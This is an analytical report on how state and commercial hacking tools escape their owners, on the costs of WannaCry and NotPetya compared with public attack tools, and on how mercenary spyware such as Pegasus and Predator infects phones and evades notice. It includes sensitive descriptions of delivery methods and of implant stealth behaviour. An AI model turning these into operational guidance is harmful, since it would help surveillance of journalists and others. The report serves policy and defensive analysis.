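Check Point, another security company, described a closer copy in February 2021. APT31, also a Chinese group, had a Windows exploit, which Check Point named Jian, that turned limited access to a computer into full control. Researchers had assumed that the group wrote it. Check Point compared it with an exploit in the Shadow Brokers' release and concluded that APT31 had copied the American original in 2014, working from the actual files. The group used its copy from 2015 or earlier until Microsoft patched the flaw in March 2017. The American defence contractor Lockheed Martin had reported the flaw to Microsoft, so APT31 had probably used the copy against an American target.

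Better internal security at the NSA might not have prevented either loss. An exploit is safest from capture if its holder never uses it, but then it produces no intelligence. Axelrod and Iliev's model includes this trade-off, but it assumes that a captured exploit is lost to its owner. The NSA apparently kept using exploits after Chinese groups had obtained them.

Spyware companies' exploits have also reached other states. In August 2024 Google reported that hackers it linked to APT29, a Russian espionage group, had placed exploits on Mongolian government websites between November 2023 and July 2024. The iPhone exploit used the same trigger as one from Intellexa, and one of the Chrome exploits closely resembled one from NSO Group. Apple and Google had already patched the flaws, so the attacks worked only on devices whose owners hadn't updated. Google didn't know how the hackers got the exploits.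 The hackers may have captured them, stolen them, or bought them from a broker who had supplied the spyware companies.

### Coruna

Coruna, an exploit kit for iPhones, passed through at least three sets of hands in a year. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) counted 23 exploits in it, forming five complete chains that together covered iOS 13.0 (released in September 2019) through 17.2.1 (December 2023).

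In February 2025 Google captured parts of an exploit chain used by a customer of a surveillance company it doesn't name. That summer the same code appeared on many hacked Ukrainian websites, including those of local shops and sellers of industrial equipment, and attacked only selected iPhones in one area. Google suspects a Russian espionage group that it calls UNC6353. By the end of the year the kit was on a very large set of fake Chinese websites, mostly about finance, which attacked any vulnerable iPhone regardless of location. Google attributes these sites to a group working from China for money. The group once put a debugging version online that still contained the developers' labels, and Google learned from it that the kit was called Coruna.

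The exploits were extensively documented in fluent English, but the thieves' implant logged its activity in Chinese. The implant looked for cryptocurrency wallets and searched the victim's notes for phrases such as "bank account". The thieves had evidently taken over somebody else's exploits and added their own implant.

Apple had patched all the flaws Coruna exploited by the time Google saw it in use, according to Ars Technica's *Feds take notice of iOS vulnerabilities exploited under mysterious circumstances* (2026). The kit also stopped running if the phone was in Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that restricts many features. It was still useful because so many people run old software.

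iVerify estimated that the criminal version had infected about 42,000 devices. The company asked a partner with access to network traffic to count visits to one of the thieves' control servers, according to WIRED's *A Possible US Government iPhone-Hacking Toolkit*, and judged from the volume that roughly that many phones may have been hacked. An iVerify executive gave the figure as "at least 42,000" in CyberScoop's *Possible U.S.-developed exploits linked to first known ‘mass’ iOS attack*. The cautious version is better. Traffic to a server is an indirect measure, since one phone can connect many times, and a count from one server misses any phones that reported to another.

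Google established the order in which the users had the exploits, but said it was unclear how the exploits passed between them. It thought the case was a sign of an active market in second-hand exploits.

Kaspersky's *Coruna* gives the best evidence of where the Coruna kit came from. In 2023 Kaspersky, a Russian security company, found spyware on iPhones on its own office network, in a campaign it named Operation Triangulation. Coruna attacks two of the same flaws, but that overlap alone proves little, because details of the flaws had been public for years and other researchers had written exploits for them. Kaspersky therefore compared the code and found that one of Coruna's five kernel exploits was an updated version of the Triangulation exploit. The other four used the same framework, and two of them dated from after Kaspersky had exposed the campaign. Kaspersky concluded that Coruna was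 a continuation of the earlier framework rather than a kit assembled from separate pieces.

The code checks for iOS 17.2 and for Apple processors released in the autumn of 2023, so someone with the source code was still working on it around the end of that year. A victim who captured an exploit during Operation Triangulation would have had only the older version. Theft, an insider leak or a resale better explains how the code got out.

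Kaspersky's comparison doesn't show who the developers were. The Russian government blamed the United States for Operation Triangulation, and the NSA declined to comment, according to CyberScoop. iVerify's press release claimed only "some evidence" that Coruna was a leaked American government framework, but its *Coruna Executive Summary* (2026), dated the same day, lists the kit without qualification as built by the United States, then leaked or stolen, and resold. Rocky Cole, a founder of iVerify, cited reasonable but inconclusive clues: the quality of the code, and comments that read like the in-jokes of American defence programmers.

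Two former L3Harris employees who knew the company's iPhone tools anonymously told the news site TechCrunch that Trenchant had developed at least part of Coruna, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Schneier (2026), in *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked*, wrote that this showed the kit was definitely American, but that TechCrunch's account of how it got out, through a Trenchant employee's sale to Russia, was speculation. Pixel Envy's *TechCrunch* likewise noted that the Williams case leaves unclear how the kit got out.

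The kit seems likely to be American in origin. The link to Williams is plausible but unproven. He was selling to a Russian broker in the right years, and suspected Russian spies did use the kit. But the first user Google saw was a surveillance company's customer, and a route from Trenchant through Operation Zero to Moscow doesn't explain how that customer got it. Operation Zero could have resold the kit more than once, or there could have been a second, unreported leak.

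### DarkSword

DarkSword, the six-flaw iPhone exploit chain, already had several users when Google Threat Intelligence Group found it in November 2025. One group used it in Saudi Arabia. The Turkish surveillance company PARS Defense used it or supplied it in Turkey that November, and another PARS Defense customer used it in Malaysia in January 2026. UNC6353, the suspected Russian group that had used Coruna, was attacking Ukrainians with it by December 2025. Google thought other surveillance companies probably had it too.

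Small differences between the copies suggest that all of them came from one developer. Each user had adapted the same basic loading code, some with little understanding of it. UNC6353's copy has a comment in Russian to the effect that a certain value should be set in case it is still needed. That copy also lacked the iOS 18.7 support that earlier users had, so UNC6353 may have received an older version.

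The users also differed greatly in how carefully they protected the code. PARS Defense scrambled much of its code and encrypted the exploits on their way to the victim's phone. UNC6353's implant still contained its debugging messages and many of the programmer's comments. DarkSword consists entirely of JavaScript, which browsers receive as text, so anyone who obtained an unprotected copy could read and alter it.

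*An Instagram ad was all it took* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Google published its findings on March 18, 2026, and that within a week someone had posted a newer version of the code on GitHub, a site for sharing software. Apple had fixed all six flaws, but iVerify and another security company, Lookout, estimated that 220 to 270 million iPhones were running vulnerable versions of iOS that month, according to Compare the Cloud's *Leaked iPhone exploit raises stakes for older Apple devices*. Antipov (2026) wrote on the Russian site SecurityLab that seven or eight independent groups were using the code by early August.

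Criminals then built businesses around both kits. *DeadTag* (Helme, 2026) describes one operation that bought more than 660 expired web addresses that had belonged to advertising and analytics firms. Thousands of websites still loaded code from those addresses, and together they received an estimated 135 million visits a month. The operator showed most visitors nothing and sold the rest to other criminals. One buyer sent iPhone users to a page that attacked them with Coruna or DarkSword, depending on the phone's software. Nobody has reported how many phones this infected, and the number of visits is a poor basis for estimating it.

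Another group, MoldyRoost, bought online advertisements for the same purpose. Roshan and Stein (2026), in *MoldyRoost*, connected the group to more than 480 web addresses and to targets in over 47 countries between May and November 2026. MoldyRoost also left its own source code exposed on one of its servers. The code refers to two further kits, one for iOS versions between those targeted by Coruna and DarkSword and one for phones patched against DarkSword. The exploits were missing, so it is unclear whether these kits work. If they do, patching the leaked flaws will protect people for less time than it appears to.

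State hackers kept using DarkSword after it became public. In October 2026, the French security company Sekoia found DarkSword in a campaign it linked to APT29, the Russian group from Google's 2024 report, according to The Hacker News' *APT29-Linked Hackers Hijack Web Analytics Script to Deliver iOS and Android Exploits* (2026). Attacks are harder to trace to spies when many criminals use the same tool.

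On November 16 an attacker planted code on the websites of at least 178 organisations, including CNN and the BBC, by hijacking a service they all used. Roshan and Stein identified the code aimed at iPhones as the exploit kits Coruna and DarkSword. According to The Hacker News' *Hijacked Optimizely Scripts Served Card Skimmer and iOS Exploit Kits* (2026), the company that analysed the attack reported no iPhones taken over. Two weeks later WhatsApp announced that it would require everyone on a vulnerable version of iOS to update it. WhatsApp didn't name the malware it was worried about, but The Hacker News thought the two kits were the likely reason (*WhatsApp to Force iPhone Users to Update iOS*, 2026).

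### What share of closed tools escapes

It is tempting to read these cases as proof that closed tools usually get out, but they can't show how often it happens. Suppose that there are *N* closed tools in the world, that a share *e* of them escapes, and that outsiders eventually notice a share *d* of the escapes. The number of known escapes, *K*, is then

*K* = *N* × *e* × *d*

and the share that escapes is *K* divided by (*N* × *d*). Only *K* is public. As an invented example, take 20 known escapes and 1,000 tools. If outsiders notice half of all escapes, 4% of the tools got out. If they notice one in twenty, 40% did. With 5,000 tools the same two answers would be 0.8% and 8%.

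The cases do give some idea of how hard quiet escapes are to notice.

| Tools | Likely route | In other hands by | Public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jian | Captured files | 2014 | February 2021 |
| Hacking Team's exploits | Outside hacker | July 2015 | July 2015 |
| Buckeye's NSA tools | Captured traffic | March 2016 | May 2019 |
| Vault 7 | Insider | Spring 2016 | March 2017 |
| Williams's eight components | Insider | About 2022 | October 2025 |
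| Coruna | Unknown | Summer 2025 | March 2026 |

The public learns that a closed tool has escaped as soon as a thief publishes it, but when a spy or broker has it, discovery can take years and often depends on luck. Symantec and Check Point recognised the Chinese copies because the Shadow Brokers had published the originals. Without that leak, researchers would probably still think Jian was a Chinese invention. Kaspersky could connect Coruna to Operation Triangulation because the earlier attackers had targeted Kaspersky itself. The CIA's review admitted that if Schulte had given the files to a foreign state instead of publishing them, "we might still be unaware of the loss". Recent escapes that nobody publicised are also missing from the record because nobody has had time to find them.

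The record is also biased in the other direction, toward failures, because successful containment is nearly invisible. When an agency uses an exploit for three years, then retires and deletes it, there is nothing to report. There may be hundreds of such exploits for each one that leaked. Counting leaked tools can also make a single theft from the NSA look like dozens of separate failures.

Counting the organizations that hold tools avoids some of this selection bias, if they are chosen for some reason other than having leaked. In 2015, most people would have named the NSA and the CIA as the American agencies best able to protect hacking tools. By the end of 2017, outsiders had published large collections from both. Two agencies are a very small sample, and both may have improved since. Still, these leaks make it hard to argue that a large collection of closed tools will stay contained for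 a decade, even if most of the tools in it never cause trouble.

The agencies could estimate leaks better than outsiders, because each knows how many tools it has. An agency could count how many of its exploits, including retired ones, match attack code that security companies have collected. Some matches would be rediscoveries, and the count would miss any copy that nobody has caught in use, but it would give the board that reviews retained flaws a rough minimum for leaks.

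## Damage from leaked state tools compared with damage from public tools

WannaCry and NotPetya, the two most expensive attacks known to have used a leaked government exploit, began less than seven weeks apart in 2017. Both spread with EternalBlue, the NSA's Windows exploit, after Microsoft had released a patch. Together they cost about $14 billion by the usual estimates. It is hard to name one attack of that size that depended on public tools, but criminals use such tools all year round in ransomware attacks, locking organisations' files and demanding money.

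### WannaCry

WannaCry was a worm, a program that copies itself between computers without anyone opening a file. It got in through the Windows file-sharing service, encrypted the computer's files and demanded a ransom in Bitcoin. The United States later blamed North Korea. The attack began on May 12, 2017, 59 days after the patch and 28 days after the Shadow Brokers published the exploit. The median organisation in Verizon's latest study took 43 days to patch a flaw fully. At that pace many networks would have been safe by then, but a worm could still spread through those that hadn't been patched. WannaCry reached more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), a report by Britain's public spending watchdog on the damage to the National Health Service (NHS).

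WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run England's hospitals and related services. It locked devices at 34 of them. The other 46 were disrupted mainly by the response to the attack. Some, for example, shut down their email as a precaution and went back to pen and paper. WannaCry also infected 595 family doctors' practices. The NHS identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the total at more than 19,000. Five hospitals had to send emergency patients elsewhere. The disruption would have been worse if a security researcher hadn't activated a "kill switch" that evening by registering a web address that WannaCry checked before locking a computer.

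Most of the infected NHS devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, so the NHS could have patched them. Its technology agency had sent critical alerts in March and April. It had also inspected 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed. The damage required both the leak and the late patching.

An earlier version of WannaCry helps show how much the leaked exploit added. Symantec later reported that in February 2017, before EternalBlue was public, attackers used almost the same ransomware against a single organisation. They spread it with passwords stolen by a variant of the public tool Mimikatz and infected a little over 100 computers. The May version used EternalBlue to spread to new victims by itself. The comparison suggests that nearly all of WannaCry's damage depended on the leak, although one small attack isn't a controlled experiment.

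The cost is much less certain than the cause. *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) collects 93 published estimates of the losses from 24 large cyber events since 1998, many from popular articles that gave no method. For WannaCry, it uses $4 billion, a figure from the risk-modelling firm Cyence. The British health department didn't know how much the attack had cost its own hospitals.

### NotPetya

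NotPetya began on June 27, 2017, 105 days after the patch. It looked like ransomware, but paying was useless because its creators, who wanted to paralyse Ukraine, had no system for tracking the keys that would unlock the files. The American and British governments publicly blamed Russia the following February (Meyer, *Russia Blamed for 'Costliest Cyberattack in History'*, 2018). American prosecutors later charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, and accused four of them of writing parts of NotPetya (U.S. Department of Justice, *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*, 2020).

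The GRU planted a back door in M.E.Doc, accounting software that companies in Ukraine used for tax reports. This put NotPetya on at least one computer inside each victim's network. From there it used EternalBlue and a second leaked NSA exploit, EternalRomance, to reach unpatched computers. It also ran code derived from Mimikatz to steal administrators' passwords and used them to log in to other computers. A password stolen from one unpatched computer could work on many patched ones. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) points out that this let NotPetya spread to computers with the patch.

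NotPetya spread to multinational companies through their Ukrainian offices. The shipping company Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. The malware cost the drug maker Merck about $670 million and the delivery company FedEx about $400 million. Heritage Valley, a two-hospital health system in Pennsylvania, went about a week without the computers it used for cardiology, radiology and surgery.

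The standard loss estimate of $10 billion comes from the White House, and Johansmeyer notes that it became standard partly because the press repeated it. Crosignani and colleagues, economists at the New York Fed and the Federal Reserve Board, added up the direct costs that eight large listed companies reported and got $1.8 billion. They left out companies in Ukraine and Russia, private firms, hospitals and government agencies, so the full direct cost must be higher.

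To measure the losses those eight companies passed on, the study compared 233 of their customers with firms of similar size in the same industry and country. After the attack, the customers' yearly profits fell by 1.3% of their assets relative to the other firms, about a quarter of what a typical company in the data earned. The customers' losses totaled $7.3 billion, four times the direct loss. The damage fell on customers with few alternative suppliers. Those with at least five suppliers in the affected industry had no measurable loss, and the eight companies' own suppliers had no statistically significant loss either.

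The $7.3 billion estimate is very uncertain. *Biggest cyberattack ever caused $15 billion loss to customers* (Roland, 2020) reported that the study's first version put customers' losses at $15 billion, and the economists halved that figure in a revision a year later. The revised estimate's standard error implies a 95% range from under $1 billion to about $14 billion. Some of the customers' lost sales probably went to rivals, in which case the world economy lost less than the customers did.

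The estimates of $1.8 billion and $7.3 billion add up to $9.1 billion, which is close to the White House figure. But the two estimates may not cover the same losses, and the agreement could be luck. A safer estimate is that NotPetya cost between several billion dollars and about $20 billion.

### Dividing the blame for NotPetya

Almost all of WannaCry's damage counts against closed tools, because it spread with an exploit that the NSA had kept secret and then lost. NotPetya relied on leaked exploits, a public tool and a malicious software update, so the comparison between closed and public tools depends on how its damage is divided among them.

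One way to attribute NotPetya's damage is to assign the whole loss to each part the attack needed. By this rule, the leaked exploits, Mimikatz and the update each caused $10 billion of damage. These figures can't be added together, because the total would be three times the actual loss. If NotPetya would have failed without any one of these parts, each figure does show how much damage removing that part would have prevented.

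Dividing the damage equally avoids the double counting and assigns $3.3 billion to each part, but the result depends on how one counts the parts. Counting EternalBlue and EternalRomance separately raises the leaked exploits' combined share to $5 billion and lowers Mimikatz's to $2.5 billion.

A third rule is to estimate how much smaller the damage would have been without the part in question. This is the most useful rule for deciding what to publish or keep secret, because it measures what a different decision could have prevented. It is also the hardest to apply. Nobody has measured how many computers NotPetya reached by each route, so the last two rows of this table use invented figures.

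| Rule | NotPetya damage blamed on leaked exploits | NotPetya damage blamed on Mimikatz | Leaked exploits' total with WannaCry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole loss to each part | $10 billion | $10 billion | $14 billion |
| Equal shares | $3.3 billion | $3.3 billion | $7.3 billion |
| Damage avoided, if most computers had the patch | $2 billion | $7 billion | $6 billion |
| Damage avoided, if few had the patch and the GRU could replace Mimikatz | $7 billion | $2 billion | $11 billion |

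Leaked exploits look worse than Mimikatz in every row except the third. That row should be taken seriously because WannaCry had been front-page news six weeks earlier, and many companies had presumably patched in a hurry. But Crosignani and colleagues mention that many firms reportedly avoid regular updates for fear of breaking their software.

The GRU would also have found Mimikatz much easier to replace than EternalBlue. The techniques for taking passwords from memory were well known by 2017, and a unit that could write NotPetya could probably have written its own password stealer. An exploit that could break into any unpatched Windows computer was much rarer. Public release matters most to attackers who, unlike the GRU, couldn't have built the tool themselves.

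The poisoned update was neither a leaked state tool nor a public one. If anything, it was a closed capability, since the GRU alone controlled the back door and used it without restraint. If each component is assigned an equal share of the damage, counting the update as closed would attribute two thirds of it to closed capabilities. It would also change the question, because no decision by the NSA or the author of Mimikatz affected the update.

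### Public tools in ransomware attacks

Ransom payments are the best-measured part of ransomware losses, because criminals usually collect them in cryptocurrency and the transactions are public. Chainalysis, a company that traces such transactions, counted about $1.25 billion in payments in 2023 and between $800 million and $900 million in 2024.

Ransom payments are only a small part of the loss. In 2024 Change Healthcare, which processes medical payments across the United States, paid a ransom of $22 million. Johansmeyer estimates in *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend* that the attack's economic cost was about $2 billion, or about 90 times the ransom. He gives a similar figure for that year's attack on CDK, whose software American car dealers use. Both attacks were exceptionally disruptive, so multiplying all ransom payments by 90 would overstate the losses.

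No good worldwide total exists for the cost of ransomware. The Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs* (2025) says that estimates of incident costs vary widely and that organisations collect the data inconsistently. The White House's economic advisers estimated that all malicious cyber activity, including espionage and fraud as well as ransomware, cost the United States between $57 billion and $109 billion in 2016. American insurance claims for cyber losses came to only about $3 billion in 2023. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) cites both figures to argue that most losses are uninsured. The yearly cost of ransomware is probably somewhere between them, but that range is too wide to be of much use.

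Public and pirated tools are common in ransomware attacks. Cisco's incident-response team found Cobalt Strike in 66% of the ransomware cases it handled in one quarter of 2020. That figure is six years old and comes from one company's cases, and Cobalt Strike's maker says the number of unauthorised copies has since fallen by 80%. But both figures cover only Cobalt Strike, and attackers who stopped using it may have switched to another tool.

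Finding a tool at the scene doesn't show that it caused the loss. The thieves who broke into Change Healthcare used a stolen password, on a remote-access system that didn't ask for a second proof of identity. Once inside a network, criminals can often get by with the administrators' own software. The damage that can fairly be blamed on a tool's being public is

*L* × *u* × *c*

where *L* is the yearly loss from ransomware, *u* is the share of the loss that comes from attacks using public or pirated tools, and *c* is the share of that part which would not have happened if the tools had never been public. Nobody has measured *c*. But one can work out how large it would have to be for public tools to match the leaked ones. WannaCry and NotPetya cost $14 billion, or $1.4 billion a year if spread over the ten years since the Shadow Brokers appeared. The losses in this table are assumptions, and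 *u* is Cisco's 66%.

| Assumed yearly ransomware loss | Loss from attacks using public tools | Value of *c* that gives $1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $3.3 billion | 42% |
| $20 billion | $13.2 billion | 11% |
| $50 billion | $33 billion | 4% |

Under the equal-shares rule, the leaked exploits caused about half as much damage, so the required values of *c* would be about half as large.

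The campaign against pirated Cobalt Strike is some evidence that *c* is low for any single tool. Most of the unauthorised copies disappeared but ransomware continued, presumably because criminals had substitutes. But many of those substitutes are also free to download, so the campaign is weak evidence of what would have happened if nobody had published any of them. Skilled gangs would then have had to build or buy their tools, and many less skilled ones might never have started. A value of 10% for public tools as a whole seems cautious, and 50% would be hard to defend. If *c* is 10% and ransomware costs around $20 billion a year, public tools do about as much damage as the leaked exploits did, and more if ransomware costs more.

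### What happens after publication

Attacks that exploit newly published flaws also add to the damage from public tools. Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, tried to measure how much attacks increase after a flaw is published. They searched records of program files downloaded by 11 million computers for files that antivirus software later recognised as exploiting a known flaw. If a file had appeared before the flaw became public, attackers had been using a zero-day. They found 18 such flaws, made public between 2008 and 2011. Once a flaw was public, attacks using it grew by a factor of between two and 100,000.

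The upper figure, five orders of magnitude, is famous but probably overstates the effect. Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads before publication but antivirus detections afterwards. The download records covered only program files, while the antivirus also caught malicious documents, so an exploit hidden in a PDF could have spread for months without being counted and then seemed to surge after publication. Bilge and Dumitras also found that the number of distinct malicious files rose by a factor of at least 183. Bad measurement is unlikely to fully explain increases this large.

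The study also found that attackers had used the average flaw for 312 days before it became public. For 15 of the 18 flaws, they had targeted fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers, which fits the usual view that zero-days are used against selected targets. But attacks using one of the other three, a flaw in how Windows displayed shortcuts, reached 1.5 million computers before the flaw was made public. Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme and is widely attributed to the United States and Israel, used this flaw, but other attackers had already been using it in different malware for more than two years.

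A rise in attacks after publication doesn't prove that silence would have been better. Attackers already knew about these flaws before they were published, and publication also lets users install a patch. The comparison of full and limited disclosure described earlier is better evidence on whether to publish, and it found that telling everyone at once made attacks spread faster.

Attackers have become quicker to exploit flaws that are made public. Of the flaws disclosed between 2008 and 2011 that appeared in the malware Bilge and Dumitras studied, 42% were in use within 30 days of disclosure. In December 2025, attackers began using the React2Shell exploit within hours of its publication.

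Most published flaws, though, lead to no known attack. According to a figure cited in *Cyber Superstorms*, an essay on how AI affects security crises, attackers are known to have used 0.5% of 48,000 publicly disclosed flaws, or about 240. The harm from publishing is concentrated in those few, which are hard to identify beforehand.

### Rare disasters and steady losses

Leaked state exploits did almost all of their measured damage in seven weeks of one year. Data from any other year would make them look nearly harmless. Ransomware, by contrast, causes losses every week, mostly too small to make the news. Most cyber incidents and claims affect small and very small businesses, according to Munich Re, a large insurer of other insurers (The Star, *Munich Re*, 2026).

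State-linked attacks in general show the same pattern as leaked state exploits. Cyentia's *IRIS2020 Xtreme* (2020) attributed one in five of the largest cyber losses over five years, and 43% of the money lost in them, to state-linked attackers. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *State-Actor Cyber Catastrophes* puts the cost of all widespread state attacks at $40 billion over 26 years, with WannaCry and NotPetya accounting for more than a third of that.

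The average of $1.4 billion a year is a poor guide to future damage because it is based on only one leak in ten years. There were two attacks, but both depended on that leak. The standard 95% range for a rate based on one event in ten years runs from about one in 400 years to one in two years. If every such leak did $14 billion of damage, the expected yearly loss could be anything from $35 million to almost $8 billion. The estimate for public tools is uncertain because, although the attacks are frequent enough to count, nobody knows how many of them the tools made possible.

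Public exploits can cause large, sudden losses too. *Cyber Superstorms* lists 15 flaws or groups of flaws since 2014 that forced defenders across whole industries into weeks of emergency work. Only one of them, the flaw behind WannaCry and NotPetya, involved a leaked state exploit. Log4Shell, the logging-program flaw, is also on the list, and the essay estimates that responding to it cost between $1 billion and $10 billion. The upper end would rival NotPetya. Much of that money went to finding and patching the faulty program, which companies would have had to do however they learned of the flaw. Such crises also seem to have become more common, rising from one every two years before 2020 to two a year since. Some of the increase may reflect better records, because CISA's emergency orders, which help identify these crises, are fairly recent.

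An attack can also cause very expensive damage without a secret exploit. Johansmeyer ranks several older worms above NotPetya, which the White House called "the most destructive and costly cyber-attack in history" (quoted in Defense Daily's *White House Blames Russian Military For NotPetya Global Cyber Attack*). He puts SoBig, from 2003, at $65 billion and MyDoom, from 2004, at $67 billion, both in 2023 prices. Both spread mainly through email attachments that people opened. The estimates are poorly documented, and it is hard to believe that either worm did more than five times as much damage as NotPetya. If they are even roughly right, the worst losses on record came from neither leaked state exploits nor public attack tools.

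Insurers and hospitals need to prepare differently for steady losses and for sudden, widespread ones. They can budget for steady losses from ordinary ransomware and learn from other organisations' mistakes. An attack like NotPetya hits thousands of organisations on the same day, when the people who could help are busy with their own networks, and it also harms customers who depend on a victim such as a shipping company. That is a reason to count a dollar lost in such an attack as somewhat worse than a dollar lost to ordinary ransomware, although ordinary ransomware may well have cost more in total since 2017. Neither total includes the harm to people such as journalists and dissidents, whose phones a government can search without costing them any money.

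## What mercenary spyware does and whom it has been used against

A government agency that can't develop its own exploits can still read a journalist's messages, because several companies sell phone hacking as a service. Researchers call these products mercenary spyware. NSO Group sells Pegasus, Intellexa sells Predator, and Paragon sells Graphite. The customer chooses whose phone to attack, and the company supplies the exploits and replaces any that a patch breaks.

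### How the spyware gets in

Predator nearly always needs the target's phone to open a link, as leaked company files that Amnesty International analysed in 2025 confirm. The link leads to a web page that attacks the phone's browser and then downloads the spyware. This spares the seller the cost of a zero-click exploit, but a suspicious target may ignore the link or send it to a forensic laboratory.

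Intellexa therefore looked for ways to open the link without the target's help. Two of its systems, Mars and Jupiter, insert the link into the target's ordinary browsing, which requires the cooperation of the target's internet or phone company. They work only on unencrypted pages, or on domestic sites whose security certificates the customer holds, and the spread of encryption has made these opportunities rarer. A newer system, Aladdin, only needs the phone to display a malicious advertisement. The customer asks a domestic mobile operator for the target's current internet address and directs the advertisement to it. Amnesty thinks Intellexa's customers could already use Aladdin in 2024. In October 2026 Citizen Lab reported the first confirmed zero-click infections through targeted advertisements. The infections were at the broadcaster Al Jazeera and used spyware from another company, Candiru.

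Pegasus first infected phones through links and later without a click. In *Codename “Morgan”* (Bautista, Layan and colleagues, 2026), a former Moroccan intelligence agent says that a target had to click in 2017, but that by 2019 an anonymous call infected the phone within five seconds. Paragon's Graphite can also infect a phone without a click. *Researchers confirm two journalists were hacked with Paragon spyware* (2025) describes an infection through Apple's iMessage.

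Once inside, the spyware uses a chain of exploits to take over the phone, much as DarkSword does, and installs an implant. Predator's implant can copy encrypted chats, emails, photos, passwords and call logs, track the phone's location and switch on the microphone. Paragon has promoted Graphite as a narrower tool that gets into messaging apps rather than the whole phone, but those apps hold most of what a spy would want from a journalist.

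The implant also has to avoid being noticed. Before sending data, Predator checks the battery level, whether the phone is charging and whether it is on Wi-Fi. It also limits its storage use and deletes itself in certain situations. Cruder products are easier to notice. Moroccan agents once installed spyware on new Samsung phones and supplied them to shops, which sold them to protesters. One activist with such a phone had to replace the battery twice.

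### The console and the licence

Operators need little technical skill. *Morocco Denied Using Pegasus. Documents and Insider Accounts Tell a Different Story* (Bautista, Layan and colleagues, 2026) includes screenshots of the Pegasus console from Panama, an early customer. Tabs open the victim's calls, messages, location, contacts, apps and photos. A page of commands lets the operator record through the phone's microphone or capture its screen.

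Customers pay according to how many phones they can watch at once. In a letter to Panama's government about an order from July 2012, NSO acknowledged a payment of $8 million, which covered 300 phones, half Android and half BlackBerry, at about $27,000 per phone. According to testimony in WhatsApp's lawsuit against NSO, the standard price for European customers between 2018 and 2020 was $7 million for 15 phones at a time, or about $467,000 per phone. Hacking phones abroad cost extra. The two prices may have covered different things, but the seventeenfold difference is consistent with other evidence that phones have become much harder to break into.

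The licence doesn't limit the total number of victims. An agency licensed to watch 15 phones at a time could watch 180 in a year if it spent a month on each.

### A phone in a hospital room

On October 21, 2022, Stelios Kouloglou was in a Greek hospital for planned surgery. He was a member of the European Parliament and a substitute member of its PEGA committee, which was investigating Pegasus and similar spyware. Citizen Lab's *Espionage Against the European Parliament* reconstructs what happened to his iPhone that day. At 10:16 the phone looked up an account belonging to the attacker. Malicious data went first to the software that controls household devices, then to the part of the phone that screens incoming messages. Kouloglou didn't have to touch anything. Two minutes after the lookup, a Pegasus process was using mobile data.

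The committee was discussing drafts of its first report, mostly by text message and email, and Kouloglou was helping to plan its visit to Greece and Cyprus. That same day Thanasis Koukakis, a Greek journalist who had himself been a victim of Predator and had testified to the committee, visited him. An operator who switched on the microphone could have heard their conversation and the doctors. Nobody outside the agency responsible knows what it collected.

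Pegasus was active on the phone again on March 6 and 7, 2023, two months before the committee adopted its report. Citizen Lab thinks the attacker probably used the same exploit. Apple had dealt with both flaws involved by February, but Kouloglou's phone was still running iOS 15.5, so an update might well have stopped the second attack. Apple had also sent him a warning on March 2, and it sent two more later. He doesn't recall seeing any of them. He didn't ask Citizen Lab to check the phone until May 2026.

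### How researchers establish an infection

Citizen Lab and Amnesty often start an investigation with someone who has received a warning from Apple. They copy the phone's activity logs and compare them with traces from earlier cases. On Koukakis's iPhone, two processes had the names of genuine Apple programs but ran from a temporary folder, where Apple's programs never run. An Egyptian target's iPhone had the same two processes in the same folder. In the Graphite case, the journalist's phone had contacted a server that Citizen Lab had already linked to Paragon.

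A match shows that the same spyware was on both phones, but researchers also have to show who made it. For Predator, the leak supplied unusually good evidence. An internal Intellexa document from July 2020 lists file names and settings that also appear in the spyware Citizen Lab recovered from attacks on Egyptians in 2021. Intellexa wrote the document to help its staff avoid detection, before Citizen Lab had published anything about Predator, so the match is hard to explain as an accident. The company's leaked training video also showed two fake Kazakh news sites that Amnesty had already identified as Predator's from their technical behaviour.

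When these laboratories say "high confidence", they usually mean confidence about which spyware was used. Identifying the customer is harder. In Kouloglou's case, the attacker's account had also appeared in attacks on Russian- and Belarusian-speaking journalists and activists in Europe, and Citizen Lab believes that each such account belonged to a single customer. His phone was infected in both Greece and Belgium, which suggests a licence covering several EU countries. Citizen Lab found no sign that the Greek government was responsible and didn't name anyone else. *EU urged to act after Pegasus hit its spyware inquiry* (Popa, 2026) reported that in July 2026, when campaigners demanded a response, the attacker was still unknown and the European Commission had said nothing.

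The evidence against Morocco is stronger. Amnesty and France's cybersecurity agency separately found the same Apple accounts in attacks in Morocco and France, and former Moroccan agents have described using Pegasus. Morocco denies using it.

A negative result is much weaker evidence than a positive one, because phones don't keep their records forever and an implant can remove itself. An Apple warning is good evidence that someone targeted the phone, but it doesn't show that the attack worked.

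### What the seller can see or stop

In 2023 NSO told the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy watchdog for EU institutions, that it "does not operate Pegasus and is not privy to the data collected". The first claim is hard to accept given the testimony from NSO's own executive about running the servers. The second conflicts with a French foreign intelligence assessment. In a December 2022 memo that Bautista and colleagues reviewed, the agency judged it "highly likely" that NSO, and possibly Israel, knew which phones the company's tools targeted and even what data they extracted. The evidence behind that assessment isn't public.

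The evidence about Intellexa is more direct. The instructor in the training video connected to a customer's system without any visible approval from the customer. Logs on the screen recorded a failed attack on someone in Kazakhstan, including the infection link, the target's internet address and the phone's software version. The phone number wasn't visible, but the computer the instructor was using had been logged in to what Amnesty concludes was the customer's main console, where operators add targets and read what the spyware has collected.

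In *Sanctioned spyware maker Intellexa had direct access to government espionage victims*, a man who services these systems describes access to customers' systems as routine, saying that customers let his company in for as long as a repair takes and watch while it works. Amnesty replied that a trainee in the training video had asked whether the system was a demonstration, and the instructor had said it was live. Amnesty also accepts that the video can't show that Intellexa had this access to every customer all the time. Intellexa's founder, Tal Dilian, denied through a lawyer that he had operated any such system.

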